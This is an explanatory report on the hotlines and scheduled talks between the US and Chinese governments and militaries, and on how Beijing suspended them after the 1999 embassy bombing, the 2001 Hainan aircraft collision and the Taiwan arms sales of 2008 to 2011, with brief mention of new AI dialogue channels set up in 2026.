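# China's suspension of talks with the United States in crises, and what it means for AI channels

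## What channels do Washington and Beijing use, and what does suspending one mean?

The United States and China have standing channels for talking to each other, from a secure telephone line between their presidents to yearly meetings of officers and officials. Many of these channels connect the US defence department with the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces. Others cover a single subject, such as narcotics, climate or artificial intelligence. When relations have broken down, Beijing has often suspended some of the talks, most often the military ones, and resumed them once tensions eased.

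Washington has also suspended or cut back military contacts. It broke them off after the Tiananmen crackdown of June 1989 until 1993, and in 2018 Defense Secretary Jim Mattis withdrew the PLA's invitation to RIMPAC, a large US-led naval exercise. The Congressional Research Service wrote in *U.S.-China Military-to-Military Relations* (2021) that one side or the other cuts back military ties from time to time in response to a perceived transgression, but it judged that Beijing was doing so less often than before. In August 2022, Beijing responded to a visit to Taiwan by Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, with eight measures at once.

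By late 2026 relations had improved again. Within three weeks in November, the two presidents met, and so did the two sides' defence officials and the officers who deal with safety at sea.

### Lines for use in an emergency

The oldest direct line connects the two leaders. According to China's Foreign Ministry, the two foreign ministers signed the agreement for a secure telephone link during Madeleine Albright's visit to China in the spring of 1998, and Jiang Zemin and Bill Clinton first spoke on it on 25 May, about South Asia and US-China relations. The link was meant to let the leaders reach each other quickly when needed, but they have also used it for ordinary business. In October 1999, for example, Clinton called Jiang to discuss China's entry into the World Trade Organization. Leaders also meet in person. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, their third meeting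 of the year according to The Jerusalem Post's *Xi says US should do 'right thing' on Taiwan*.

The Defense Telephone Link, one level down, is the secure line between the two defence ministries. It took about five years to set up. *U.S.-China Military Contacts* (Kan, 2014) records staff-level discussions in 2003 and a formal US proposal in February 2004. The PLA gave no encouraging sign until June 2007, and the two sides signed an agreement in February 2008. That May, Admiral Timothy Keating, who commanded US forces in the Pacific, made the first operational call, to tell a deputy chief of the PLA's general staff about two US transport aircraft carrying relief supplies to Sichuan after an earthquake. US defence secretaries and chairmen of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the most senior US officers, have since used the line to speak to their Chinese counterparts.

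The link was meant for managing crises and building confidence, but it saw little use in early confrontations. When Chinese ships harassed US surveillance ships in March 2009, Defense Secretary Robert Gates told reporters that he had not used it. The Obama administration then began using it for routine conversations as well. In 2015 the two militaries added video and negotiated an annex that was supposed to make crisis calls normal practice. The Congressional Research Service noted that some observers still thought China was reluctant to use the link or commit to any crisis protocol.

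Calls between theatre commanders run over the same equipment. A theatre commander is in charge of all forces in one region, so these calls connect the officers whose ships and aircraft encounter each other. Biden and Xi announced in November 2023 that the calls would resume, according to a Pentagon readout of the defence ministers' meeting in May 2024. In September 2024 the head of US Indo-Pacific Command spoke by video with the commander of the PLA's Southern Theater Command.

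Two more channels are each meant for a single subject. *Seatbelts for Speeders* (Freeman and McFarland, 2026), an essay on China's use of crisis lines, mentions a 2016 hotline for cybercrime and related matters. In September 2026, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents.

### Meetings on a calendar

The other channels are meetings with a set date, agenda and host. The most senior regular military meetings used to be the Defense Consultative Talks, which began in 1997 at vice-ministerial level. They seem to have lapsed. In *Halt of Sino-US military talks shows country's resolve to safeguard core interest*, an article in the state-run *China Daily*, Jiang (2022) found no public record of a round after 2014.

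The yearly Defense Policy Coordination Talks, held one level lower, still take place. A US deputy assistant secretary meets a senior officer from the international office of the Central Military Commission, which commands the PLA. The delegations review policy and set the year's programme of military exchanges. At the 19th round, held in Washington in December 2025, Alvaro Smith told Major General Ye Jiang that the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the defence department) wanted a wider range of military contacts, according to the U.S. Department of War's *Readout of December 2025 U.S.-China Defense Policy Coordination Talks* (2025). Sources date the talks to either 2005 or 2006 because a special policy dialogue in early 2005 led to the first formal round in December 2006.

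That special dialogue was an attempt to get past an impasse in an older forum, the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, or MMCA. The U.S. Department of Defense and China's Ministry of National Defense signed it in Beijing on 19 January 1998, under the title *Establishing a Consultation Mechanism to Strengthen Military Maritime Safety*. Its stated aim is a common understanding of what the two countries' naval and air forces do at sea when they operate in accordance with international law. The text is short and provides for three things:

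- a yearly meeting of two to three days, which the two countries host in turn and to which each sends a delegation under an admiral or general;
- working groups of specialists, who study items that the yearly meeting has agreed on and report back to it;
- special meetings on a particular matter of concern, if both governments want one.

A government that cannot take part must notify the other in writing, and either can end the agreement with three months' notice. The agreement sets no penalty for not taking part.

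The MMCA also contains no procedure for talking during a crisis and no rules for how ships and aircraft should behave when they meet. Kan concluded that it only arranged meetings, "to talk about talking". The two militaries later set out rules of behaviour in a 2014 memorandum and added an annex on air encounters in 2015. MMCA meetings now review how the two forces have carried out that memorandum, most recently in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November 2026, as China Military Online reported in *China, US hold annual session of 2026 Military Maritime Consultative Agreement* (2026).

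The two militaries have never fully agreed on what the MMCA is for. US officers wanted to limit it to operational safety. The PLA objected to US ships and aircraft gathering any intelligence within 200 nautical miles of China's coast, and in 2008 it proposed discussing policy differences at the meetings, which the US side opposed. Kan reports an assessment that dangerous encounters continued because the two countries' interests clashed, not because they misunderstood each other. If that is right, even well-attended MMCA talks could do only a limited amount to prevent such encounters, which also limits the harm from suspending them.

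The Crisis Communications and Prevention Working Group, a much newer military meeting, dates from 2020. Defence officials and PLA officers use it to discuss how they would communicate in an emergency, but neither side can call it during one. At the October 2024 session, they discussed how to increase contact at times of high tension, according to the Pentagon's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025). The fourth session took place in Washington on 2 and 3 November 2026. Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026) names the leading participants as Cynthia Carras, a principal director in the Pentagon's policy office, and Senior Colonel Wang Wei. By then, the two militaries had promised a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible", according to *China and the United States reach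 eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), a list of results from Xi's visit to Washington that September published by Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency.

Functional talks, those on one practical subject, mostly involve civilian departments. The Counternarcotics Working Group is typical. The two governments launched it in January 2024, and senior officials met in Washington that July, according to U.S. Indo-Pacific Command's *Readout of the U.S.-PRC Bilateral Counternarcotics Working Group Senior Official Meeting* (2024). By September 2026, police and drug agencies from the two countries had solved several cases together and caught dozens of suspects, according to Xinhua. The two governments have also held separate talks on climate and on arms control. The latest functional talks are the AI Dialogue, which the two governments established in September 2026 to discuss the risks and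 benefits of AI. The White House calls it the Super Intelligence Dialogue, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

A telephone line and a scheduled meeting fail in different ways. A line fails when one government calls and nobody with authority will take the call. This happens within minutes or hours, just when the line is needed, and the public may hear of it only if the caller complains. Beijing does not have to announce anything, and the line still works the next day. A meeting fails when one government cancels it, usually publicly. Missing one session does little immediate harm, but the officers lose a chance to review the past year's close encounters, and the loss grows with each missed round.

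Working-level talks can also continue while senior-level contact fails. In November 2024 the two militaries held their yearly MMCA meeting. The same month the PLA turned down a meeting with the US defence secretary, and late that year it ignored a request for a call from the chairman of the Joint Chiefs. The schedule of working meetings alone would have made relations look normal.

### What "suspension" covers

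"Suspension" is the usual general term for stopping a channel in a way that allows it to resume. Beijing has done this in several ways, some of which it distinguishes in its announcements.

| Form | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Cancelled | Beijing announces that a set of talks is off | In August 2022 Beijing cancelled three sets of military talks, among them the MMCA meetings, as Jiang reported |
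| Suspended | Beijing announces a halt and leaves the arrangement in being | In May 1999 Beijing suspended the dialogue on human rights, according to China's Foreign Ministry |
| Postponed | Beijing puts talks off, with or without a new date | In the same announcement of May 1999 Beijing postponed high-level military contacts and consultations on arms control |
| Visit refused | Beijing declines to receive an official or a ship | In 2010 the PLA declined to host Gates, who, as Kan records, went in January 2011 instead |
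| Call unanswered | Chinese officials do not pick up or ring back | After a US and a Chinese aircraft collided in April 2001, the PLA did not answer or return US calls, as Kan also records |

It is hard to tell how much the choice of word matters. In 2022 Beijing cancelled the military talks but only suspended cooperation on matters such as climate and justice. A PLA researcher, speaking anonymously to Jiang, took this to mean there was very likely "no possibility" of resuming the military talks. But the defence policy talks and the MMCA were both meeting again in 2024. On this evidence, "cancelled" expresses more anger than "suspended" but does not reliably indicate how long the break will last.

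Some interruptions are never announced, and the two governments don't agree on who caused them. No MMCA meetings took place in 2007. The December 2020 session did not take place either, and each government blamed the other. Any count of Chinese suspensions is therefore a little uncertain, since talks can stop because of a dispute over the agenda as well as a decision to punish.

### Why Taiwan is the usual trigger

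Beijing has stopped talks most often over Taiwan, but also over grievances such as US reconnaissance flights, sanctions and the indictment of Chinese hackers. The dispute over Taiwan goes back to the Chinese Civil War, when the Communist Party took the mainland and the defeated Nationalists retreated to the island. Taiwan has governed itself ever since. Beijing regards it as a Chinese province and has vowed to take control of it, by diplomacy or force.

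The United States has made conflicting commitments on Taiwan. In 1979 it recognised the government in Beijing, cut official ties with Taiwan, and announced that it would withdraw its troops from the island and end their defence treaty. The same year Congress passed the Taiwan Relations Act, which has since governed US policy towards the island and provides for the United States to supply it with arms for its defence. In a joint communiqué with Beijing on 17 August 1982, as quoted by China's Foreign Ministry, Washington said it did not seek a long-term policy of arms sales to Taiwan. It promised that its sales would not exceed the level of the preceding years in quality or quantity, and said it intended to reduce them gradually until the matter reached "a final resolution".

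When a US administration sells weapons to Taiwan, it can cite US law, while Beijing can cite the 1982 communiqué to object. When Washington announced the sale of 150 F-16 fighters in 1992, China's Foreign Ministry called it a serious violation of the communiqué. The argument returns each time the administration sends Congress an arms sale notification, the formal notice of a planned sale. Neither government can settle it by explaining itself better, because each already knows the other's position.

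Beijing also calls Taiwan one of its "core interests". In its 2025 report, the Pentagon describes these as issues so central to China's national revival that the official position on them is not open to negotiation or compromise. It lists three: the Communist Party's rule, economic development, and sovereignty and territorial claims, which include Taiwan. This is the Pentagon's interpretation, but Chinese commentary on the 2022 measures used the term in a similar way. Meng Xiangqing of the PLA's National Defense University told state television that the US military had damaged the political foundation of the relationship by providing security for Pelosi's visit, and that China had "no choice" but to cancel the talks as a countermeasure. Beijing officially uses "countermeasures" for steps it takes against an act that it says violates its interests, so the term assigns responsibility for the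 break to the other government.

A dispute over Taiwan may soon test these channels again. At their meeting in November 2026, Xi told Trump that the United States must keep "doing the right thing" on Taiwan to avoid great turbulence in relations, according to the Chinese account quoted in ABC News' *Xi tells Trump US must do 'the right thing' over Taiwan* (2026). A proposed $14 billion sale of missiles, anti-drone weapons and air-defence systems to the island was then awaiting Trump's approval, and he had already called it a possible "negotiating chip" with Beijing.

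## What happened to the talks after the 1999 embassy bombing and the 2001 aircraft collision?

The US and Chinese presidents had shared a direct telephone line for just under a year when US-led NATO forces bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in May 1999. In April 2001 a US surveillance aircraft and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan, an island off China's south coast. Neither crisis began over Taiwan. Beijing cut off military communication after the bombing. After the collision, Chinese officials left US calls unanswered for most of a day, but Washington then cut back military contacts. Writers on US-China relations sometimes wrongly list 2001 as another case of Beijing cutting off military communication.

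### The embassy bombing

NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade on 7 May 1999 (8 May in China), during its war with Yugoslavia over Kosovo. According to Kan, NATO had mistaken the building for a Yugoslav military supply facility. Three people died and 20 others were injured, according to HISTORY.com's *President Clinton apologizes to Chinese leader for embassy bombing*, and Chinese officials did not accept that the bombing was an accident.

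The United States began apologizing at once. On 8 May Secretary of State Madeleine Albright wrote to the Chinese foreign minister, expressing "sincere sorrow" and saying that NATO had not meant to hit the embassy. She also complained about the crowds outside US missions in China. Protesters trapped the US ambassador in his embassy and burned a building at the consulate in Chengdu, so US officials also urgently needed to reach Chinese leaders about the safety of their staff.

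Bill Clinton and Jiang Zemin spoke by telephone on the night of 14 May, about a week after the bombing. *Chinese and U.S. Presidents Held Phone Conference* (2000), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, notes that Clinton had asked for the call and had already written to Jiang. It mentions no earlier conversation. Early on 14 May, Beijing time, Clinton had received the Chinese ambassador, Li Zhaoxing, at the White House and signed a book of condolence. Jiang told Clinton that he had seen the letter and an account of the meeting, so a message given to the ambassador had reached him within the day, at a time when the leaders themselves were barely talking. Clinton apologised again and promised an investigation, and Jiang asked for a full one with published results.

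Jim Moriarty, the political counsellor at the US embassy in 2001, remembered silence in the first days after the bombing. In The Wire China's *Eleven Days Part II* (2026), an oral history of the 2001 collision, he said Chinese officials had responded the same way both times, waiting for their leaders to decide what to do.

In May 1999, China's Foreign Ministry also announced that Beijing was postponing high-level military contacts and consultations on arms control and nonproliferation, and suspending the dialogue on human rights. The announcement did not include talks on China's entry to the World Trade Organization (WTO). Beijing separately refused to let US Navy ships visit Hong Kong.

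China's announcement suspended only "high-level" military contacts, so technical ones could continue. A Chinese delegation that included PLA officers was in the United States from 9 to 20 May to discuss air traffic control. On 18 May, eleven days after the bombing, it visited Edwards Air Force Base in California for a briefing on how controllers there handle civilian and military flights. Kan also lists a visit to Qingdao that month by a US Navy working group under the MMCA, but gives no day, so it may have come before the bombing.

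### How the talks came back in 1999 and 2000

In July 1999 the United States agreed to pay $4.5 million in compensation for the Chinese casualties. Congress appropriated $28 million for the damaged embassy for fiscal year 2001.

The military contacts returned in steps. Beijing let US Navy ships back into Hong Kong in September 1999. In November Kurt Campbell, then a deputy assistant secretary of defence, spent three days in Beijing discussing how to resume the rest, and in early December the two militaries joined Hong Kong's yearly search-and-rescue exercise. Kan considers the contacts resumed from 24 January 2000, eight and a half months after the bombing, when Lieutenant General Xiong Guangkai arrived in Washington for the Defense Consultative Talks. The yearly MMCA meeting followed at the end of May, and Defense Secretary William Cohen visited China in July.

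Some of that delay probably had little to do with the embassy bombing. On 9 July 1999 Taiwan's president, Lee Teng-hui, called the island's relations with the mainland "special state-to-state ties". The PLA flew fighters across the centre line of the Taiwan Strait and held exercises on the coast facing Taiwan. Tension fell only after an earthquake struck Taiwan on 21 September. The military talks might have resumed sooner without Lee's statement, so eight and a half months is a poor measure of how long Beijing meant to punish Washington for the bombing alone.

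The resumption of talks on civilian subjects is harder to date. By October 1999 Clinton was telephoning Jiang about WTO entry, so trade was back on the presidents' agenda within about five months of the bombing. Xiong's talks in January 2000 covered weapons proliferation and missile defence, so part of the arms control agenda returned through a military meeting. Kan's chronology records military contacts and gives no date for the resumption of the separate arms control consultations or the human rights dialogue.

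### The collision and the first day

US officers had tried to warn the PLA before the collision. Chinese fighters began aggressively intercepting US surveillance flights in December 2000, and Washington protested formally on 28 December. Admiral Dennis Blair, who commanded US forces in the Pacific, told The Wire China (*Eleven Days Part I*, 2026) that he approved a further warning a few weeks before the collision. He said the US defence attaché in Beijing delivered it, but he never found out whether the officials who received it passed it on.

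A US Navy EP-3, a slow four-engined aircraft that gathers electronic signals, collided with a Chinese naval F-8 fighter about 70 miles off Hainan at 9:07 a.m. on 1 April 2001, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China-U.S. Aircraft Collision Incident of April 2001* (2001). The fighter crashed and its pilot, Wang Wei, was lost. The EP-3 fell thousands of feet before its crew regained control and landed it, without verbal clearance, at Lingshui, a PLA Navy airfield on Hainan. Beijing said that the EP-3 had suddenly veered into the fighter. The Congressional Research Service thought it more likely that Wang had misjudged a close pass.

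The crew's last message to their command was that they had landed and were okay. After that, Blair said, the Chinese side communicated nothing.

Joseph Prueher, the US ambassador in Beijing, was unusually well placed to reach Chinese officials because he was a retired admiral who had held Blair's command and knew senior PLA officers. Kan recounts that when Prueher visited China in December 1997, a PLA naval officer asked him what he had been thinking during the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1995–96. Prueher said he remembered wishing he had the officer's telephone number. In April 2001 he had the numbers, but neither the PLA nor the Foreign Ministry answered or returned his calls.

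The Foreign Ministry finally received Prueher that evening, ten to twelve hours after the collision. Speaking years later, he and Darryl Johnson, a State Department official who was handling the crisis in Washington, gave different times. Prueher remembered an urgent summons at about nine. Johnson said the meeting was at seven, according to ADST's *A U.S.-Chinese Mid-Air Collision and the Letter of Two Sorries* (2016), from an archive of American diplomats' oral histories. Beijing made its first public announcement about 13 hours after the collision.

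Washington had meanwhile issued a short statement saying that the aircraft had made an emergency landing and asking for the crew's early release. According to Johnson, Chinese officials resented the statement and said that the two governments should have dealt with the matter at a much higher level, perhaps between the presidents. But Dennis Wilder, who headed China analysis at the CIA, told The Wire China that Jiang, the foreign minister and the defence minister would not take US officials' calls.

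### Eleven days of messages

The Foreign Ministry's silence lasted hours, and the leaders' refusal to take calls went on much longer. From the second day, however, the two governments exchanged messages almost constantly by other means. The main steps, mostly from the day-by-day account of the Congressional Research Service, were these:

| Date | What passed between the two governments |
|---|---|
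| 1 April | The Foreign Ministry receives Prueher in the evening and accuses the US aircraft of causing the collision |
| 2 April | President George W. Bush complains publicly that Beijing has given no timely answer to his request for access to the crew |
| 3 April | Jiang says that the United States must take full responsibility and stop its reconnaissance flights; around midnight the US defence attaché sees the crew for the first time |
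| 4 April | Jiang leaves on a tour of Latin America; Secretary of State Colin Powell writes to Vice-Premier Qian Qichen |
| 5 April | Bush says he regrets the loss of the pilot; the Pentagon suggests the MMCA as a basis for discussing the collision |
| 6 April | Qian writes back, reportedly asking again for an apology; officials close to both presidents exchange drafts of a US letter |
| 8 April | Powell says on television that the United States is sorry about the pilot but has nothing to apologise for |
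| 11 April | Prueher delivers the agreed letter, and Beijing announces that the crew may leave |
| 12 April | The 24 crew members fly out of Hainan |

The Foreign Ministry told US diplomats that they could see the crew on the second day. The defence attaché and a consular officer reached Hainan late on Monday 2 April, but a Chinese officer turned them away, and they did not get in until late on Tuesday. Johnson concluded that a promise by the Foreign Ministry did not necessarily bind the military.

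Powell's letter of 4 April 2001 was apparently the turning point. Qian was travelling with Jiang and, as Johnson remembered it, was "not available" to take a call from Powell. But he accepted the letter, sent through the Chinese ambassador in Washington, and replied within two days. In 1999, Clinton also got a written message to Jiang before the two spoke. In both crises, letters and ambassadors worked when US officials could not reach a senior Chinese leader by phone.

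Prueher also used private contacts. An aide to Jiang had once told him that the Foreign Ministry would not always present his views as he wished, and had named two men close to Jiang whom he could approach instead. Prueher had got to know both over tea before the crisis, and during it he went to them when he thought his message was not getting through correctly.

Prueher and Assistant Foreign Minister Zhou Wenzhong spent the first two days arguing about whose fault the collision was. Kenneth Lieberthal, a China scholar who happened to be in Beijing, then advised dropping the question and simply calling it a collision, and Prueher proposed this to Powell. The two sides still had to settle the apology. The final letter expressed "sincere regret" over the missing pilot and aircraft. It said the United States was "very sorry" for the loss of Wang Wei and for the EP-3's entry into China's airspace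 without verbal clearance.

The letter's wording let each government describe the result differently. US officials said they had expressed sorrow without accepting blame. Tang Jiaxuan, the Chinese foreign minister, had language experts polish the Chinese translation, and wrote in his memoirs that his government had forced the United States to hand over a formal apology. Prueher alone signed the letter, so Bush and Powell did not have to put their names to it.

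Jiang's trip to Latin America was due to last 13 days, until 17 April, and Beijing released the crew on the 12th. Those dates don't fit Johnson's recollection that the talks almost stopped when Jiang left and revived when he came home on about 9 April. Wilder took the trip as a good sign, because a leader who expected the crisis to get worse would have stayed in Beijing. He also noticed Jiang's remark in Chile about people who bump into each other in the street and say "excuse me", and told Bush that Jiang would settle for less than a formal apology.

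### Which government limited military contacts in 2001?

The letter committed the two governments to meet on 18 April to discuss the collision. The MMCA was the obvious framework because it provided for special meetings. Beijing decided against using it and ruled out talks between the two militaries, so Pentagon officials met a delegation led by the Foreign Ministry. China therefore refused a military channel, but only for that one meeting.

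The broader restrictions came from Donald Rumsfeld, the US defence secretary. Before the collision, he had begun reviewing exchanges with the PLA to judge whether they gave the United States enough openness and access in return. In a memorandum on 30 April, his office told senior Pentagon officials that he had directed "the suspension of all Department of Defense programs, contacts and activities" with China until further notice. Reporters obtained the document two days later, and the Pentagon retracted it within hours, according to News On 6's *PENTAGON will review, but not suspend, contacts with China* (2001), an Associated Press story.

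In its correction, the Pentagon blamed the staff, saying they had "misinterpreted" Rumsfeld, who wanted officials to review and approve each contact case by case (U.S. Department of State, *Defense Statement on Military Contacts with China*). On 3 May the White House spokesman, Ari Fleischer, said this had been "the White House understanding all along" (U.S. Department of State, *White House Report, May 3*, 2001).

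An unnamed Pentagon official, however, told the Los Angeles Times (2001) that Rumsfeld had meant to break off all contacts. In Kan's account, Rumsfeld settled on case-by-case approval after the White House objected to a suspension, which gives the official's version some support but doesn't prove what Rumsfeld originally intended.

Rumsfeld reduced contacts with China after the 2001 collision. He told reporters on 8 May that he had decided against visits to China by US ships and aircraft and against social contacts, because "it really wasn't business as usual". CBS News' *Rumsfeld Blocks China Contacts* reported that a senior official travelling with him later confirmed that the reduction was meant to signal displeasure at China's handling of the collision. Chinese officers, for example, no longer received invitations to seminars at the Pentagon's Asia-Pacific study centre in Honolulu.

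Kan's entries for 2001 list no Chinese suspension of military exchanges, and later events also suggest that the United States was the reluctant side. After Vice President Hu Jintao met Rumsfeld in the spring of 2002, Chinese media reported that the two had agreed to resume exchanges, but the Pentagon's spokeswoman said they had agreed only that their representatives would discuss how to proceed. That June, the Chinese defence minister told a visiting US official that China was ready to improve military relations.

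Summaries often leave out Rumsfeld's restrictions. Haenle (2021), in *Why the U.S. and Chinese Militaries Aren’t Talking Much Anymore*, does not mention them and cites the 2001 collision as one of the most notable cases of Chinese officials suspending crisis communication. That description is defensible if it refers to the unanswered calls and China's refusal to use the MMCA that April, but the United States was responsible for the later decline in military exchanges. Haenle also misdates the 1999 Belgrade bombing to 1990.

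### Suspension and silence compared

Beijing announced which talks it was stopping in 1999, and the effects lasted for months, but it announced no general suspension in 2001. The Military Maritime Consultative Agreement (MMCA) and the presidential line were already in place in 2001, but on the first day neither helped US officials find out what had happened to the 24 crew members. The Defense Telephone Link would not exist for another seven years. Beijing's silence was short, but Washington had to speak publicly about its crew before hearing from Beijing.

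Most of the channels took longer to return after the 2001 collision than after the 1999 bombing, largely because of the US restrictions.

| Channel | After the bombing of 7 May 1999 | After the collision of 1 April 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Special MMCA meeting on the incident | None recorded | 14 September 2001, five and a half months |
| Yearly MMCA meeting | 28 May 2000, nearly 13 months | 10 April 2002, about 12 months |
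| US Navy port call | September 1999 in Hong Kong, about four months | 24 November 2002 in mainland China, almost 20 months |
| Defense Consultative Talks | 24 January 2000, eight and a half months | 9 December 2002, 20 months |
| Visit to China by the US defence secretary | 11 July 2000, 14 months | October 2005, four and a half years |

The PLA had long wanted Rumsfeld to visit, because it regarded a visit as the full resumption of military relations. When he went in 2005, he told reporters that the collision had "clearly set back" those relations, according to DVIDS's *Rumsfeld Arrives in China to Discuss Security Issues, Concerns*. He had doubts about the exchanges before the collision, so the delay was not entirely a punishment for it.

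The dispute over the aircraft continued through the summer of 2001. Beijing would not let the EP-3 fly home, so US technicians took it apart and a chartered Russian cargo plane carried the fuselage out on 3 July. China then billed the United States for about $1 million, including the cost of detaining the crew. The Pentagon offered $34,567 and called the sum non-negotiable, but Beijing rejected it.

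Safety talks resumed sooner than senior meetings. The special MMCA session in Guam that September dealt with questions the collision had raised, including how military aircraft should fly near each other and what rights a damaged one has to land. Rumsfeld's case-by-case rule evidently allowed it. Blair said that Chinese pilots behaved much better once US surveillance flights resumed, though he had also arranged for US fighters to stay close by. Behavior at sea improved less. In September 2002, a month after another MMCA meeting in Hawaii, Chinese patrol ships and aircraft harassed the USNS Bowditch, an unarmed US survey ship, in the Yellow Sea.

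## When has Beijing answered Taiwan arms sales by stopping talks?

The US administration chooses when to notify Congress of an arms sale, and Beijing has often had months to prepare its response, whereas nobody planned the Belgrade bombing or the Hainan collision. Since 2008, Beijing has twice responded to a large sale by suspending a broad set of military talks, in October 2008 and January 2010. Most of the large sales since then, including the two biggest, did not lead Beijing to suspend any talks, as far as the public record shows.

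### October 2008

Beijing had responded similarly the year before. After George W. Bush's administration notified Congress of sales in September and November 2007, the PLA refused some exchanges, including that October's MMCA meeting, as Kan records. In November China's Foreign Ministry also turned US Navy ships away from Hong Kong, including two minesweepers seeking to refuel before a storm and the aircraft carrier Kitty Hawk, which had planned a Thanksgiving visit. But China agreed in principle to the Defense Telephone Link when Defense Secretary Robert Gates visited Beijing that month, and the Defense Consultative Talks went ahead in December.

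The 2008 package was larger. On 3 October the administration notified Congress of about $6.5 billion in weapons, mainly Patriot missiles and Apache helicopters. By the following Monday Beijing had told Washington which contacts it was dropping. The Spokesman-Review's *China cancels military contacts with U.S*, an Associated Press story, gives the list as US officials described it:

- a visit to the United States by a senior Chinese general, cancelled;
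- port calls by naval vessels, cancelled;
- meetings on stopping the spread of weapons of mass destruction, postponed indefinitely;
- an exchange on humanitarian aid and disaster relief, due before the end of November, from which China withdrew.

Beijing kept working with Washington on the Iranian and North Korean nuclear programmes. US officials made the cancellations public. According to China Daily (2008), China's defence ministry did not comment directly on the reports and said only that the sale had "severely hampered" military relations. China had already stated its underlying demand in January 2008, when a vice-chairman of the Central Military Commission told Admiral Timothy Keating in Beijing that the United States must end arms sales to Taiwan.

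Accounts differ on how much Beijing stopped. *China: Reaction to Taiwan Arms Sales* (Paal, 2010) describes a suspension of all military exchanges, while Kan writes that the PLA suspended "some but not all" of them. Kan's chronology lists no military meetings between 3 October and mid-December, which fits Paal's description. But in January 2009 the two navies coordinated patrols against pirates off Somalia, so at least some practical contact survived.

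The Pentagon had to ask twice before the talks resumed. David Sedney, a deputy assistant secretary of defence, failed to restart them on a visit to Beijing in December 2008. He returned on 27 February 2009, nearly five months after the sale and a month after Barack Obama took office, and held the yearly Defense Policy Coordination Talks, which he called "the best set of talks" he had experienced. PLA officers still complained to him about arms sales, US legal limits on military contacts and the Pentagon's annual report on China's forces. The more senior Defense Consultative Talks followed in June.

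### January 2010

Obama notified Congress of no major arms sales to Taiwan in 2009, then notified it of five on 29 January 2010. The sales were worth $6.4 billion in total and included Patriot missiles, Black Hawk helicopters, minehunting ships and command equipment. Kan reports criticism of this practice of holding sales back and announcing them on a single day, because the delay could lead Beijing to expect a change in US policy and raise its demands.

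This time Beijing announced the suspension itself. The next day Huang Xueping, a defence ministry spokesman, said that China would suspend scheduled visits between the two armed forces (Li, Hou and Xie, 2010, *China suspends military visits with US*). He said the US government must stop the arms sales and end its military ties with Taiwan to avoid further damage. No US president could easily agree to this, because it would mean abandoning a policy that rests on an act of Congress.

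Beijing also postponed vice-ministerial meetings on strategic security, arms control and nonproliferation, threatened sanctions on the American companies involved, and warned that cooperation on international problems would suffer. Paal thought the threat to companies was new only in being stated officially, since Beijing had already punished Boeing for earlier sales. Kan adds that a Chinese embassy official called an American defence executive on a personal phone one weekend that February and gave an implied warning.

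The suspension was narrower than the one in 2008. Paal noticed that the Chinese ministries had cancelled "all scheduled" exchanges and referred elsewhere to "a portion" of them. He suggested that Beijing may have been following a senior Chinese general's call to keep the exchanges China valued and cancel those the United States valued. It may also have learned from 2008 that cancelling everything reduced its control, because restarting the talks had demanded more of it than it liked.

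Events over the following months support Paal's reading. Admiral Mike Mullen, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said on 22 February that he knew of no ongoing military activity that China had called off. The aircraft carrier Nimitz visited Hong Kong that month. In April a Pentagon official discussed missing American servicemen with PLA officers in Beijing, and in May the head of US Pacific Command met a deputy chief of the PLA's general staff there. Deputy Secretary of State James Steinberg's February meetings in Beijing were postponed only until early March. The PLA did decline a conference at the US Naval War College and visits by American officers in training. The April and May meetings contradict the later claim in The Diplomat's *Another US-China Dialogue Bites the Dust* that China severed all military contact for nearly a year.

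Beijing's refusal to receive Gates made the suspension much more visible. Gates and a senior Chinese general had agreed in October 2009 that he would visit in 2010, and he hoped to go in June, after a security conference in Singapore. Chinese officials replied that it was "not a convenient time", according to Arab News, which called this the highest-level postponement so far. China's Foreign Ministry did not publicly give a reason, Fox News reported in *China gives no explanation for turning down US Defense Secretary Gates visit*.

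Gates blamed the PLA, telling reporters it was "significantly less interested" in the relationship than China's political leaders were, VOA reported. He also said that the United States had sold arms to Taiwan for 30 years and that this was "not new news to the Chinese", according to DVIDS. General Ma Xiaotian, a deputy chief of the PLA's general staff, said in Singapore that the suspension now applied only at the highest level, The Hindu reported.

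The arms sale may not have been the only reason for the refusal. On 20 May, Seoul had announced that North Korea sank a South Korean warship, the Cheonan, in March. Beijing kept supporting North Korea, and Kan suggests that the arms sale may have been a convenient excuse when a US visit would have been awkward. China's defence minister, Liang Guanglie, later cited difficulties with timing. But the PLA itself blamed arms sales, according to Kan, and Ma had called them the biggest obstacle to military ties only weeks earlier. The January sale therefore probably contributed, even though the refusal came more than four months later.

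Contacts then returned over about six months:

- On 1 July Ma said that Gates was welcome "at a time which is workable for both sides", according to The Washington Times' *Officials welcome visit by Pentagon chief* (2010).
- In late September a deputy assistant secretary of defence visited Beijing. The PLA said it wanted to resume all exchanges but insisted on calling the meeting "working-level".
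- In October the defence minister invited Gates to visit in January, and the MMCA met in Honolulu.
- On 10 December the two sides held the Defense Consultative Talks in Washington.
- On 9 January 2011 Gates arrived in Beijing, ten days before President Hu Jintao's state visit to the White House. Kan thinks the PLA issued the invitation partly to improve the atmosphere for Hu.

The suspension therefore lasted eight months if it ended with the September meeting, and more than eleven if it ended with Gates's visit.

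### Sales that stopped few talks or none

On 21 September 2011, Obama notified Congress of his next large package, $5.9 billion in sales mostly to modernise Taiwan's F-16 fighters. The PLA kept the Defense Consultative Talks, which met in Beijing that December, but Kan lists four other exchanges that it postponed: a visit by the head of US Pacific Command, a tour by the US Army Band, an anti-piracy drill in the Gulf of Aden and a medical exercise with a Chinese hospital ship. The commander's visit took place nine months after the sale, by which time a different admiral held the post. The anti-piracy drill took place a year after the sale, and the band's tour 13 months after.

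In 2011, the PLA postponed ceremonies, exercises and one senior visit, but the officials responsible for policy kept meeting. Beijing can show displeasure this way with little harm to either military.

From 2015 to 2020, U.S. administrations notified Congress of five large arms packages for Taiwan, including $8 billion worth of new F-16s in August 2019, the largest sale of the period up to then. China is not known to have stopped any talks over these packages. Its Foreign Ministry instead threatened or announced sanctions on the American manufacturers after sales in 2015, 2019 and 2020.

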